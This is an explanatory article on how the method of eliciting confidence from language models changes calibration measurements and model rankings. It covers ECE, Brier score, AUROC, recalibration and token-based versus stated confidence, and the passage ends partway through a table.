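# How the method of eliciting confidence changes which language model looks better calibrated

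## What calibration is and how a confidence score is obtained

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather service that announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of them. Researchers apply the same standard to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models often produce false statements, and Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that users cannot tell which statements to trust. A confidence score beside each answer would help if answers marked 90% were right nine times in ten. Other software can use the score too. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a diagnostic network that hands the case to a doctor when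 its confidence is low.

A confidence score is a value from 0 to 1 that people read as the probability that a model's answer is correct. An evaluator has to choose a method of obtaining this score, called an elicitation method, because language models do not supply a single score with each answer. The evaluator can compute the score from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, ask the model for a percentage, count how often repeated answers agree, or train a second, small model to predict correctness from the first model's internal states. These methods can give different scores for the same answer, so a finding that one model is better calibrated than another may hold for only some elicitation methods.

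### Definition and measures

Guo and colleagues put the standard definition this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with $c$ for the confidence score,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so its outcome cannot show that 0.8 was the wrong score for it. Calibration compares scores with outcomes on a particular set of questions, and the scores can be any numbers between 0 and 1, however they were obtained. "Model A is well calibrated" therefore means that the scores a particular procedure obtained from model A on particular questions are well calibrated, though people usually leave out the procedure and the questions.

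No finite test can check the condition exactly, because most exact values of $c$ occur once or never. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use them by default. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

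$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their mean confidence. A lower ECE is better. For example, a model might give five answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right, and five with a confidence of 0.6, of which two are right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are $|0.8-0.9| = 0.1$ and $|0.4-0.6| = 0.2$. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

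The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Among the ten answers above, a right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. The measure comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts score 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.42. Brier summed the error over both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those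 of the formula above.

A line of algebra shows why hedging does not pay. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and receives the score $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero only when $c$ equals $p$, so reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score. The second term doesn't depend on $c$. It is small when the chances lie near 0 or 1, so that the scores can separate answers that are almost surely right from answers that are almost surely wrong. Because a Brier score combines the two terms, the model with the lower score could be worse calibrated but much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, therefore warns that a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration.

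AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that second ability alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means the scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, and random scores would give 0.5. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 2, and the scores tie in 10. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24$, or about 0.71.

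ECE responds to the level of the scores, and AUROC only to their order. The ten answers show it if one keeps the answers and changes the scores:

| Scores for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first five, 0.6 for the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 for the first five, 0.4 for the rest | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering the scores to 0.8 and 0.4 removes all the calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Giving every answer 0.6, the overall accuracy, also brings ECE to zero, but then the scores can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A constant score can also have a lower calibration error than a real model's scores. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to write a confidence beside its answers to arithmetic problems. On a test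 set of multiplication and division, the model's written confidence had a calibration error of 19.0 percentage points, by a measure close to ECE, while a constant fixed in advance had an error of 8.5.

Whether the level of the scores matters, or only their order, depends on how they are used. Someone who multiplies the score by the cost of a mistake needs the level to be right, while a clinic that re-examines the least confident tenth of its cases needs only the order to be right. Kim and Kang add that ECE treats a score as a probability of correctness, and that a score computed from token probabilities need not be one.

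### Recalibration

Recalibration can often correct a wrong level. An evaluator takes answers whose correctness is known, fits a function from raw score to observed accuracy, and applies it to the scores of new answers. Isotonic regression, a common way to fit the function, finds the non-decreasing step function closest, in squared distance, to the outcomes. Fitted to the ten answers above, it would map 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4, as in the table's second row. If the answers at 0.9 had been less accurate than those at 0.6, both groups would have received the same value, because the function cannot decrease. Such ties can change AUROC slightly, according to scikit-learn's guide.

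The method needs enough labelled data. The same guide recommends isotonic regression over a simpler S-shaped curve when more than about 1,000 labelled examples are available; with fewer, the steps fit noise in the sample. The new questions also need to resemble the ones the method was fitted on, an assumption Guo and colleagues make explicitly. With language models, the prompt has to stay the same too. Kim and Kang computed token-based scores for one fixed set of answers after two different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 after one and 0.732 after the other, and a recalibration function fitted under one prompt did not carry over to the other.

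### Four elicitation methods and the access they need

Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its output. For an answer of several tokens, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Both methods require access to token probabilities.

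Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the number the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Collecting it requires only the output text.

Sample agreement, or self-consistency, is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that match the answer being evaluated. If seven of ten match, the score is 0.7. This method needs only output text, but the evaluator has to sample the model repeatedly for each question and decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

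A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether an answer is correct. It needs access to those activations and labelled examples for training.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how one answer can have several confidence scores. Asked "What is 952 – 55?", GPT-3 correctly answers 897. When asked for its confidence, it writes 61%. An evaluator could instead use the probability of the tokens that make up "897", or append a true-or-false question and use the probability of "True". Nothing in how a language model works forces these scores to agree.

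Methods can be meaningfully compared only if their scores describe the same thing. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish scores for a particular answer from scores for a question as a whole, such as a measure of how widely the model's answers vary. Only scores for a particular answer can be calibrated in the sense defined above. Kim and Kang also require that the scores and the verdict of right or wrong all refer to the same answer. This rule is easy to break because a prompt that asks for a confidence score can also change the answer.

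Surveys commonly sort the methods by access, as *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does with the labels "black-box" and "white-box". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls a method white-box if it needs either token probabilities or internal states. That label is too coarse for comparing commercial models, because a provider can return token probabilities through its API, the interface by which outside programs send requests to the model, without releasing the model's weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, so Lin and colleagues could compute token-based scores for the model without having its weights.

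### A worked reversal

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions and each is right 80% of the time. Model A states 95% confidence in every answer, and its token confidence is always 0.82. Model B always states 85%, and its token confidence is always 0.60. The numbers are invented, and the scores are constant to simplify the arithmetic by putting every answer in one bin. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out this constant case, in which a model with accuracy $a$ and constant confidence $q$ has an ECE of $|a - q|$ and a Brier score of $q^2 + a(1-2q)$.

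| Elicitation method | A: score | A: ECE | A: Brier | B: score | B: ECE | B: Brier | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.163 | B |
| Token confidence | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.200 | A |

Model B is better calibrated when measured by stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.05 against 0.15 for A, but A is better calibrated when measured by token confidence, with 0.02 against 0.20 for B. The model with the better Brier score also changes. Both results are correct, and the models, questions and answers are the same in both rows.

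A difference in accuracy can change ECE even when two models state the same confidence. Under the formula $|a - q|$, two models that always state 95% have ECEs of 0.15 and 0.25 if one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Yang and colleagues use the phrase "ranking reversal" for changes of order that appear once accuracy is controlled. In the table above, accuracy never varies, so the reversal comes from the elicitation method alone.

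The errors are also in opposite directions, which ECE doesn't show because it uses absolute values. Model A's stated confidence is too high, so a user who relied on it would accept too many wrong answers. Model B's token confidence is too low, so a system that relied on it would send correct answers for unnecessary checking. When scores vary from answer to answer, as they do in practice, ECE can be larger than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, but never smaller.

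This reversal comes entirely from how high the scores are. Each model gives every answer the same score under a given method, so the scores can't rank the answers, and AUROC is 0.5 in all four cases. Recalibration would map all four constants to 0.80, removing both the reversal and the difference between A and B. A reversal in AUROC would be harder to remove, because no strictly increasing function of the scores can change their order.

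### Interaction and confound

People tend to say that the elicitation method "confounds" comparisons of this kind. The word covers two different problems, and they have different remedies.

Suppose an evaluator measures every model by stated confidence. The comparison is fair, and B wins it, but it does not show that B would also win by token confidence. The effect of changing the method depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction between model and method. Going from stated to token confidence lowers A's ECE by 0.13 and raises B's by 0.15. An interaction can be too small to reverse the order. If B's token confidence had been 0.81, B would have stayed ahead by either method, with its lead cut from 0.10 to 0.01. More questions or more careful grading will not remove an interaction, because it is a property of the models. The evaluator can measure by several methods, or can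 claim only that B's stated confidence is better calibrated than A's, which may be all that a chatbot's users need to know.

If the evaluator measures different models by different methods, model and method are confounded: they vary together, so their effects cannot be separated from the data. For example, if the evaluator listed Model A under two names, once with its stated confidence and once with its token confidence, the model would appear to be two models with ECEs of 0.15 and 0.02, although the difference comes entirely from the method.

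This kind of confound does harm even when there is no interaction. Suppose stated confidence raised every model's ECE by exactly 0.10 over token confidence. Either method alone would rank the models the same way, but a table that mixed the methods would still put some models in the wrong order. Such tables are tempting to compile because evaluators can obtain token probabilities and internal states for openly released models but not for many others. Wang and Zhang (2026) observe in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many mainstream models are reachable only through APIs that withhold both.

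Subtracting a constant 0.10 is unlikely to correct the mixed table, because the effect of the method varies. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports both kinds of score for seven models on a multiple-choice test. In African languages the ECE was 0.561 by stated confidence and 0.429 by token confidence, while in English the two were essentially equal. The correction would therefore have to change with the language. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3, it would have to change sign between types of question. On arithmetic questions with several correct answers, the Brier score was 0.220 by stated confidence and 0.374 by token confidence, while on multiplication and division it was 0.155 by stated confidence and 0.104 by token confidence. Lin and colleagues had trained the model to state its confidence but took the token probabilities without any such training, so part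 of the difference may come from the training. Even so, a correction estimated on the first set of questions would have made the comparison worse on the second. An evaluator with a mixed table has to measure the models again by one method available for all of them.

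## The case for reading token probabilities

Token confidence is the elicitation method closest to how a language model works. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. The model has already computed these probabilities when it produces an answer, so reading them takes no extra computation. They also vary continuously, whereas written percentages tend to cluster at a few values. In *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) noticed that the models they tested kept returning the same few high expressions of confidence, which leaves many answers tied.

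Training gives another reason to expect token probabilities to be calibrated. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, and its penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. As with the Brier score, the average penalty is lowest when the probabilities are the true ones. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a model gives one answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would lower the average penalty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that if such a correction is easy to learn, training should already have made it, so large gaps of this kind should not remain.

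Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when there is no such correction left to make. The argument then relies on the fairly weak assumption that pre-trained models have learned the easy corrections. Because these models are trained to predict text and not truth, the argument supports calibrated answers only where the text after a question usually gives the right answer, and only until further training changes the objective.

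### Several scores for one answer

In an invented example, a model answers "What is the capital of Mongolia?" with "Ulan Bator", written as the three tokens "Ul", "an" and "Bator", to which it gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90. The second probability is low because the model could also have spelled the name "Ulaanbaatar". Let $p_t$ be the probability of the answer's token number $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and let $T$ be the number of tokens in the answer.

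In a multiple-choice version, the prompt labels four cities with letters. The model assigns a probability of 0.72 to A, a total of 0.08 to the other three letters, and the rest to tokens that are not options. For P(True), a second prompt shows the model its answer, and the model assigns 0.63 to "True" and 0.27 to "False".

| Variant | Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, multiple choice | $p_A/(p_A+p_B+p_C+p_D)$ | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.90 |
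| Sequence likelihood | $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$ | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$ | cube root of 0.513 | 0.80 |
| P(True) | $p_{\text{True}}/(p_{\text{True}}+p_{\text{False}})$ | 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.70 |

Sequence likelihood is the probability of one exact string, so it can be low even if the model is nearly sure of the city. It also shrinks with length; twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. The length-normalized version, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, would give 0.95 for those twenty tokens, but it is no longer the probability of any event. P(True) estimates the probability that the answer is correct instead of the probability of its wording, but it requires a second pass through the model. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, avoided most of that extra computation by appending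 the true-or-false question to the original response. The software then processed 88% fewer tokens, and calibration was about as good.

The choice among these variants can decide which model looks better calibrated. Ma and colleagues scored whole responses to mathematics problems, including the reasoning, with both the geometric and the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a lower ECE than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B with the arithmetic mean (0.053 against 0.124). The smaller model had the lower ECE with the geometric mean (0.092 against 0.117), and it also looked better calibrated with P(True).

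On SVAMP, an easier set, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 82.7% and 82.0%. The larger one led by 0.011 on the arithmetic mean and trailed by 0.135 on the geometric mean. Some of these leads are small enough to be noise, but the 0.135 gap is not obviously noise. The two rankings differ only in how Ma and colleagues averaged the same probabilities. "Measured by token confidence" is therefore an incomplete description of a method, because it omits how the probabilities were averaged.

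### Before and after post-training

Much of the early evidence for reading token probabilities comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study at Anthropic of models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities across a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It also depended heavily on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Kadavath and colleagues expected calibrated answers only when the prompt listed the options, because otherwise the probability would spread over paraphrases such as "Washington" and longer versions of the name.

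"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" uses P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, because the probability of an answer to an open question is split among its paraphrases. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually sat near 0.5. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less than calibration, so the model could already tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but its probabilities didn't match how often it was right. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers, including the one it had to judge, improved the scores further on tasks with short answers.

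Nearly all of this concerned models that had only been pre-trained. Chat models also go through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. The argument from next-token prediction does not cover that stage. Kadavath and colleagues found that one RLHF model looked very poorly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. This means dividing the model's raw outputs by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. In a choice between two options, it turns 0.95 into about 0.76. The same temperature worked on three different tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without changing their order.

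GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the ECE of its option probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. GPT-4 still compared well with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, when the two were ranked only by the probability of the chosen option. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where its probabilities averaged 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level.

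Post-training does not always worsen calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models before and after post-training. At every size, the post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC with all three elicitation methods. The prompt may explain part of the disagreement with the GPT-4 result. Tao and colleagues computed their token score using a prompt that also asked the model for its confidence, and models without post-training often fail to follow such instructions.

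Token confidence can also be better calibrated than stated confidence after post-training, even when it is too high. Zhang and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Baichuan2-13B, on four multiple-choice datasets, and token confidence had a lower expected calibration error than stated confidence for both models on every dataset. On MMLU, Llama's error was 0.224 with token confidence and 0.325 with stated confidence, while Baichuan's was 0.135 and 0.199.

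### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies extend that result to many more models. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 on tasks such as multiplying matrices or tracing the output of a program. The answers are long, but a computer can check each element exactly, so no human or model has to judge them. Token-based scores beat stated confidence on both calibration and AUROC, by statistically significant margins. Among the token-based scores, the sum of the log probabilities was best at separating right elements from wrong ones, but others were better calibrated.

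Amit and colleagues recalibrated the scores before computing ECE, so their calibration result describes corrected scores and gives little evidence about whether the raw token probabilities were at the right level. Among the elements of a single long answer, the scores also often did hardly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared option-letter probabilities with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, using seven open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The letter probabilities were far better calibrated. However, the paper scored any stated-confidence reply without a readable answer and percentage as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. Letter probabilities could not fail in this way, so some of the difference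 may come from formatting.

The advantage of letters also does not carry over to free text. Nikas and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B open questions and used length-normalized likelihood as the score. The model was right 42.6% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.543 by a smoothed version of ECE. Assigning 100% to every answer would have been barely worse, with an ordinary ECE of 0.574. The raw score would have badly misled anyone who used it as a probability, though recalibration reduced the error substantially.

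Ma and colleagues' study of mathematics shows that some token scores can be well calibrated without any correction. It did not test stated confidence, so it cannot show that token scores are the better choice.

### The text before the answer

The main objection is that a token score depends on everything the model reads before the answer, as well as on the answer itself. Kim and Kang measured how much the preceding text matters, using five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question datasets, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt, taken from work by Tian and colleagues (2023) on stated confidence, asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then held the answer, the stated probability and the verdict of right or wrong fixed. They fed the answer back to the same model after different texts and read its token probabilities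 each time.

The rise in the mean score from 0.149 to 0.732 came from swapping the bare question for the prompt that had produced the answer.

| Score for the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two ECE figures for token confidence are almost the same, but the scores err in opposite directions. They were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Which text gave the better ECE depended on the model's accuracy. The original prompt was better in 8 of the 10 cases where the model was right more than half the time, and in none of the cases where it was right less than half the time.

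AUROC rose in all 20 combinations. This is the more serious finding because the new text changed the order of the answers, not only the level of the scores. The new text also reversed whether token or stated confidence did better in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie both times. The shift was at least as big in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in versions without post-training, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20.

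Kim and Kang also rebuilt the prompt piece by piece to see how each part affected AUROC. With only the question, and "Answer:" at the start of the reply, AUROC was 0.549. Changing "Answer:" to "Guess:" raised it to 0.611, and adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.719. The rest of the output template raised it to 0.759, and adding the request for a probability left it at 0.757. Asking for a probability therefore did not improve the order of the scores, but it raised their level from 0.663 to 0.732.

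The instruction to be brief made the largest difference. A plausible reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a clipped answer partly measures style. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Even the plain prompt there asked for a single letter, and the gap in ECE between the methods moved by 0.057 or less for four of the five models. (Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, with shifts of 0.148 and 0.343.) The better method under AUROC never flipped. There were also no clear flips on open questions between the short-answer instruction and the full prompt. The objection is therefore much stronger against scores read after a bare question than against scores read under a prompt that fixes the form of the answer.

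Kim and Kang compare token and stated confidence within each model and do not rank the models, so the flips they report are between the two signals. Their results still give a reason to worry about rankings, because if the original prompt tends to improve ECE where accuracy is high and worsen it where accuracy is low, changing the prompt could reorder models that differ in accuracy.

Defenders of token scores can reply that the score should be read in the prompt where it will be used, as Kim and Kang also recommend. No text is a neutral baseline, but the obvious choice for a system that decides whether to show its own answer is the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang's second set of answers, collected with the short-answer instruction, supports this choice. The token scores for these answers had their highest AUROC, 0.775, under the prompt that generated them, compared with 0.730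 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question.

The reply is less convincing when someone wants to compare models. An evaluator can give every model the same wording, but the text before the answer also includes the markup around the user's message, called a chat template, which differs between models. The reply also doesn't help a system that checks answers from elsewhere. When scored under the confidence prompt, an answer the model had written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher, on average, than one it had written to the same question under the other prompt. A threshold set on a model's own answers would be too strict for answers from other sources.

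Stated confidence is also sensitive to irrelevant details, so using it instead of token probabilities replaces one dependence on wording with another. Kim and Kang placed answers of their own choosing after "Guess:" and let the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the dataset's standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two received the same number. When the correct answer on TriviaQA was in the less usual form, the wrong answer received slightly more confidence. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not identify whose answer it was.

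Kim and Kang turn all this into a checklist for anyone who publishes such a comparison:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- confirmation that the token score and the verdict both refer to the model's own answer
- the full text before the scored answer, chat template included, and the place where the answer starts
- the rule for combining token probabilities
- the grading rule and the answer format
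- a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE
- the way of estimating ECE, with its bins
- paired intervals for the difference, naming a winner only where they exclude a tie
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model

Some of the items matter more than others. Changing the estimator of ECE moved the gap between token and stated confidence by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287. Stricter grading moved the gap by 0.181 when the token score was read after the bare question, but by only 0.005 when the score was read after the original prompt. Published work often omits such details. Kim and Kang audited fifteen methods from twelve earlier studies, and for four of them a reader has to infer what text came before the score.

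### After a long chain of reasoning

Kim and Kang's models answered immediately. Many current models first write out a long chain of reasoning, and this changes what the probability of the final answer means. For a question $x$, a chain of reasoning $r$ and an answer $a$,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

The left side is the chance that the model reaches the answer $a$ by any chain of reasoning. The token score of the answer is only the last factor, for the one chain that the model wrote. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of reasoning its way to 42 and a 40% chance of reasoning its way to 36. Once it has written "so the total is", the next token is almost certain either way, because the earlier reasoning largely determines the answer. The score is therefore close to 1 for both answers, although the model would reach 42 only 60% of the time.

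Ma and colleagues found this saturation in practice. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B was right on 95.8%, 81.0% and 97.2% of the problems in three datasets, and the ECE of its answer tokens was 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028. Each ECE equals the model's error rate on that dataset, which is what happens when every answer has a confidence of about 1. An evaluator who ranked such models by ECE would therefore be ranking them by accuracy.

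P(True) does not reliably avoid saturation. A Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 32% of the problems in the hardest set, and its P(True) scores there had an ECE of 0.634, close to the 0.68 that certainty in every answer would give. Saturation also occurs outside mathematics. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and the larger GPT-4o on 22.7%. Thousands of questions were therefore tied, even though token probabilities can in principle vary continuously.

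Averaging token probabilities over the whole response recovers some of the lost information. In Ma and colleagues' tests, average token probabilities tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. No single token was enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the small differences added up. The arithmetic mean over the full response had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer tokens in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset.

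This score measures how predictable the response was under the model's own probabilities, which may not change in step with the model's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE of the full-response mean was 0.053 on GSM8K, where accuracy was 82%. On a version of the same problems with harder numbers, accuracy fell to 35% and the ECE rose to 0.457, because confidence did not fall with accuracy. Recalibration can correct the overall level of confidence on one dataset, but Ma and colleagues found that, for answer-token scores, a correction fitted on the harder problems generally made calibration worse on the easier ones.

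Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained to reason, and also tried prompting ordinary models to reason step by step. They scored only the final answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by 78% and improved ECE by 61%, in relative terms, but lowered AUROC by 23%. In their statistical analysis, the higher accuracy explained the gain in ECE, and reasoning itself had no significant further effect. So a reasoning model can look better calibrated by token ECE than the same model without reasoning training, even though its scores are worse at identifying its mistakes.

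## The case for asking the model to state its confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence requires only output text, so the method works on every language model, including closed models whose providers return no token probabilities. It also works on systems that have no usable probabilities, such as those that call on outside sources for part of an answer, a case Lin and colleagues raised in 2022.

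Stated confidence is also available to users, who can ask a chatbot "How sure are you?" but can't look up the probability of a token. To find out whether users can rely on a model's stated confidence, evaluators should measure it directly, even if other signals give different results.

A more theoretical argument is that a confidence score should reflect confidence in a claim, regardless of its wording. Lin and colleagues point out that a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is confident about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". A token probability, however, depends partly on the wording, as the two spellings of Ulan Bator showed. An evaluator could in principle add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases, but a complex claim has too many to list.

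Lin and colleagues expected GPT-3 to need training before it could state useful numbers. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence equal to the share of problems of that kind it got right. They then tested it on other kinds of problem, including some with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. On these, the calibration error was 16.4 percentage points for stated confidence and 33.7 for the probability of the answer's tokens. That fits the argument for stated confidence, since a model must divide its token probability among many primes even if it is sure of each. But a trained true-or-false score, which doesn't divide probability among the right answers, had an error of 38.4, so something else also affected the results. On multiplication and division problems, which have only one right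 answer, token probability had a lower calibration error and Brier score than stated confidence.

### Ways of asking

Training turned out to be optional. Lin and colleagues got nearly the same calibration by putting fifty worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, and a year later Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, simply asked chat models for a number. They compared several ways of asking, and most later work uses some version of these:

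- **Answer and number together.** The prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct.
- **Number after the answer.** The model answers first, and a second message asks for the probability.
- **Several guesses.** The model lists, say, four candidate answers with a probability for each. The evaluator takes the candidate with the highest probability as the answer.
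- **Verbal scale.** The model picks a phrase from a fixed list that runs from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", and the evaluator converts the phrase to a number.

The choice matters a good deal. These are the ECEs for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA):

| Form of the request | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
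| Answer and number together | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number after the answer | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, in one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Verbal scale, numbers from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Verbal scale, numbers fitted to accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

(Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average "(squared)" gap, so it is safest to compare their figures only with one another.)

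The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology studies in which people became less overconfident when they considered alternatives first. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step before answering did not help in the same way.

The two verbal-scale rows use the same prompt and the same phrases. In the first, the numbers come from a survey in which 123 people interpreted the phrases. In the second, each phrase gets the model's accuracy on other questions where it used that phrase, which is a kind of recalibration. On SciQ, this difference alone lowers the ECE from 0.166 to 0.064.

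The same problem arises in a variant where the model isn't asked for its confidence, and a second model converts the hedges in its ordinary answer, such as "I think" or "probably", into a number. This variant is the closest to what users read, but the score depends on the second model's interpretation as well as the first model's wording. If the second model interprets some styles of hedging more accurately than others, the scores could favour models that write in those styles.

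### Stated confidence against the other signals

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and on all 817 from TruthfulQA. Most of the models did not offer token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the probability of an answer by sampling ten replies and counting how many agreed. The paper therefore compares stated confidence with sample agreement, though people often cite it as showing that stated confidence beats token probabilities. Each cell gives the ECE for sample agreement, then for one stated guess, then for four.

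| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
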